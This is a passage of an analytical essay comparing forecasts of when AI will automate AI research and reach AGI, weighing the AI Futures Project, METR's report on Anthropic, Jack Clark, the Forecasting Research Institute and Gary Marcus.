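Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028, which matches his existing median. The group also judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*, and at 75% of that speed the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

METR's report on Anthropic then overturned these forecasts within a few days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also gave TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's working definition of AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

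They changed their minds so quickly because the report surprised them. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They estimated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
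|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

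Five of the six point to 2027, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of the methods start from the same few facts about Anthropic: how fast its scores rose, what its staff said in surveys, and how its own models rated their work. If METR's 1.9 is too high, several of the dates move later together. The method that matches METR's estimate most closely gives the earliest date, but that date moves later when the method must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The group admitted that it had written the post in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors, though it doubted they would change the main conclusion.

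Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up for 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3 times, according to Zvi. He was about right if AI's true contribution is at the bottom of METR's range. In the spring, before the report, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. His private estimate, which Kokotajlo cited in August, was that AI made research staff about 1.7 times as productive. By the rule his own numbers imply, that would speed up progress by only 13%, so he and METR had very different views of what was happening inside the companies.

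Zvi was surprised that others were surprised. He pointed out that Anthropic had already put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card six weeks earlier, and that people inside the labs had been saying for months that their private information was alarming. He had already moved his own dates, and the report changed them only a little.

Jack Clark of Anthropic also shortened his timeline. He wrote in his newsletter that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, where he had previously thought 2028 more likely, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He cited the recent results in mathematics and TasteVal, a test of how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results. TasteVal compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at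 about a thirtieth of their average cost, and AI's score had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. But the test supplied the problems, so it did not measure whether AI can choose a good one, which is closer to the ability models lacked when METR asked them to design evaluations.

Clark's earlier date is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast. A country of geniuses should be able to improve AI without human help, and on Greenblatt's path AI gains that ability a month before powerful AI arrives. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought 2028 more likely for that ability, so he can hardly have expected powerful AI in early 2027, though in 2025 he had called that date "pretty well on track". His new date of 2027 is compatible with the forecast but could also mean as late as December.

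METR was more cautious about the future than the people who used its report. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July carried little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

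### People who expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, published much later dates in June 2026. Its median expert gave 2050 for AGI and its median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

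The word "every" makes the definition demanding, because the date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. A system that could do the work of scientists and lawyers but not of kindergarten administrators would not qualify. But the definition can't explain the whole gap, because TED-AI also has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project thought it might well arrive before 2028. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI that automates its own development would then quickly learn everything else.

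The experts answered in April and May, before Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic. The institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems by the end of 2026, according to *Understanding AI*. One such miss proves little, but it is in the same direction as the errors of 2022 and 2023.

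Gary Marcus, who in 2025 had put AGI between 2033 and 2040, still denied in September 2026 that Astra qualified as AGI. The results on everyday tasks and on judgement support that view. His older argument that progress from scaling had slowed has less support, because Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than in the two years before. His dates and Naam's doubts both depend on AI having trouble with work that can't be checked automatically. OpenAI's agents still needed help with most half-day tasks in October, but their success rate on those tasks had nearly tripled in seven months.
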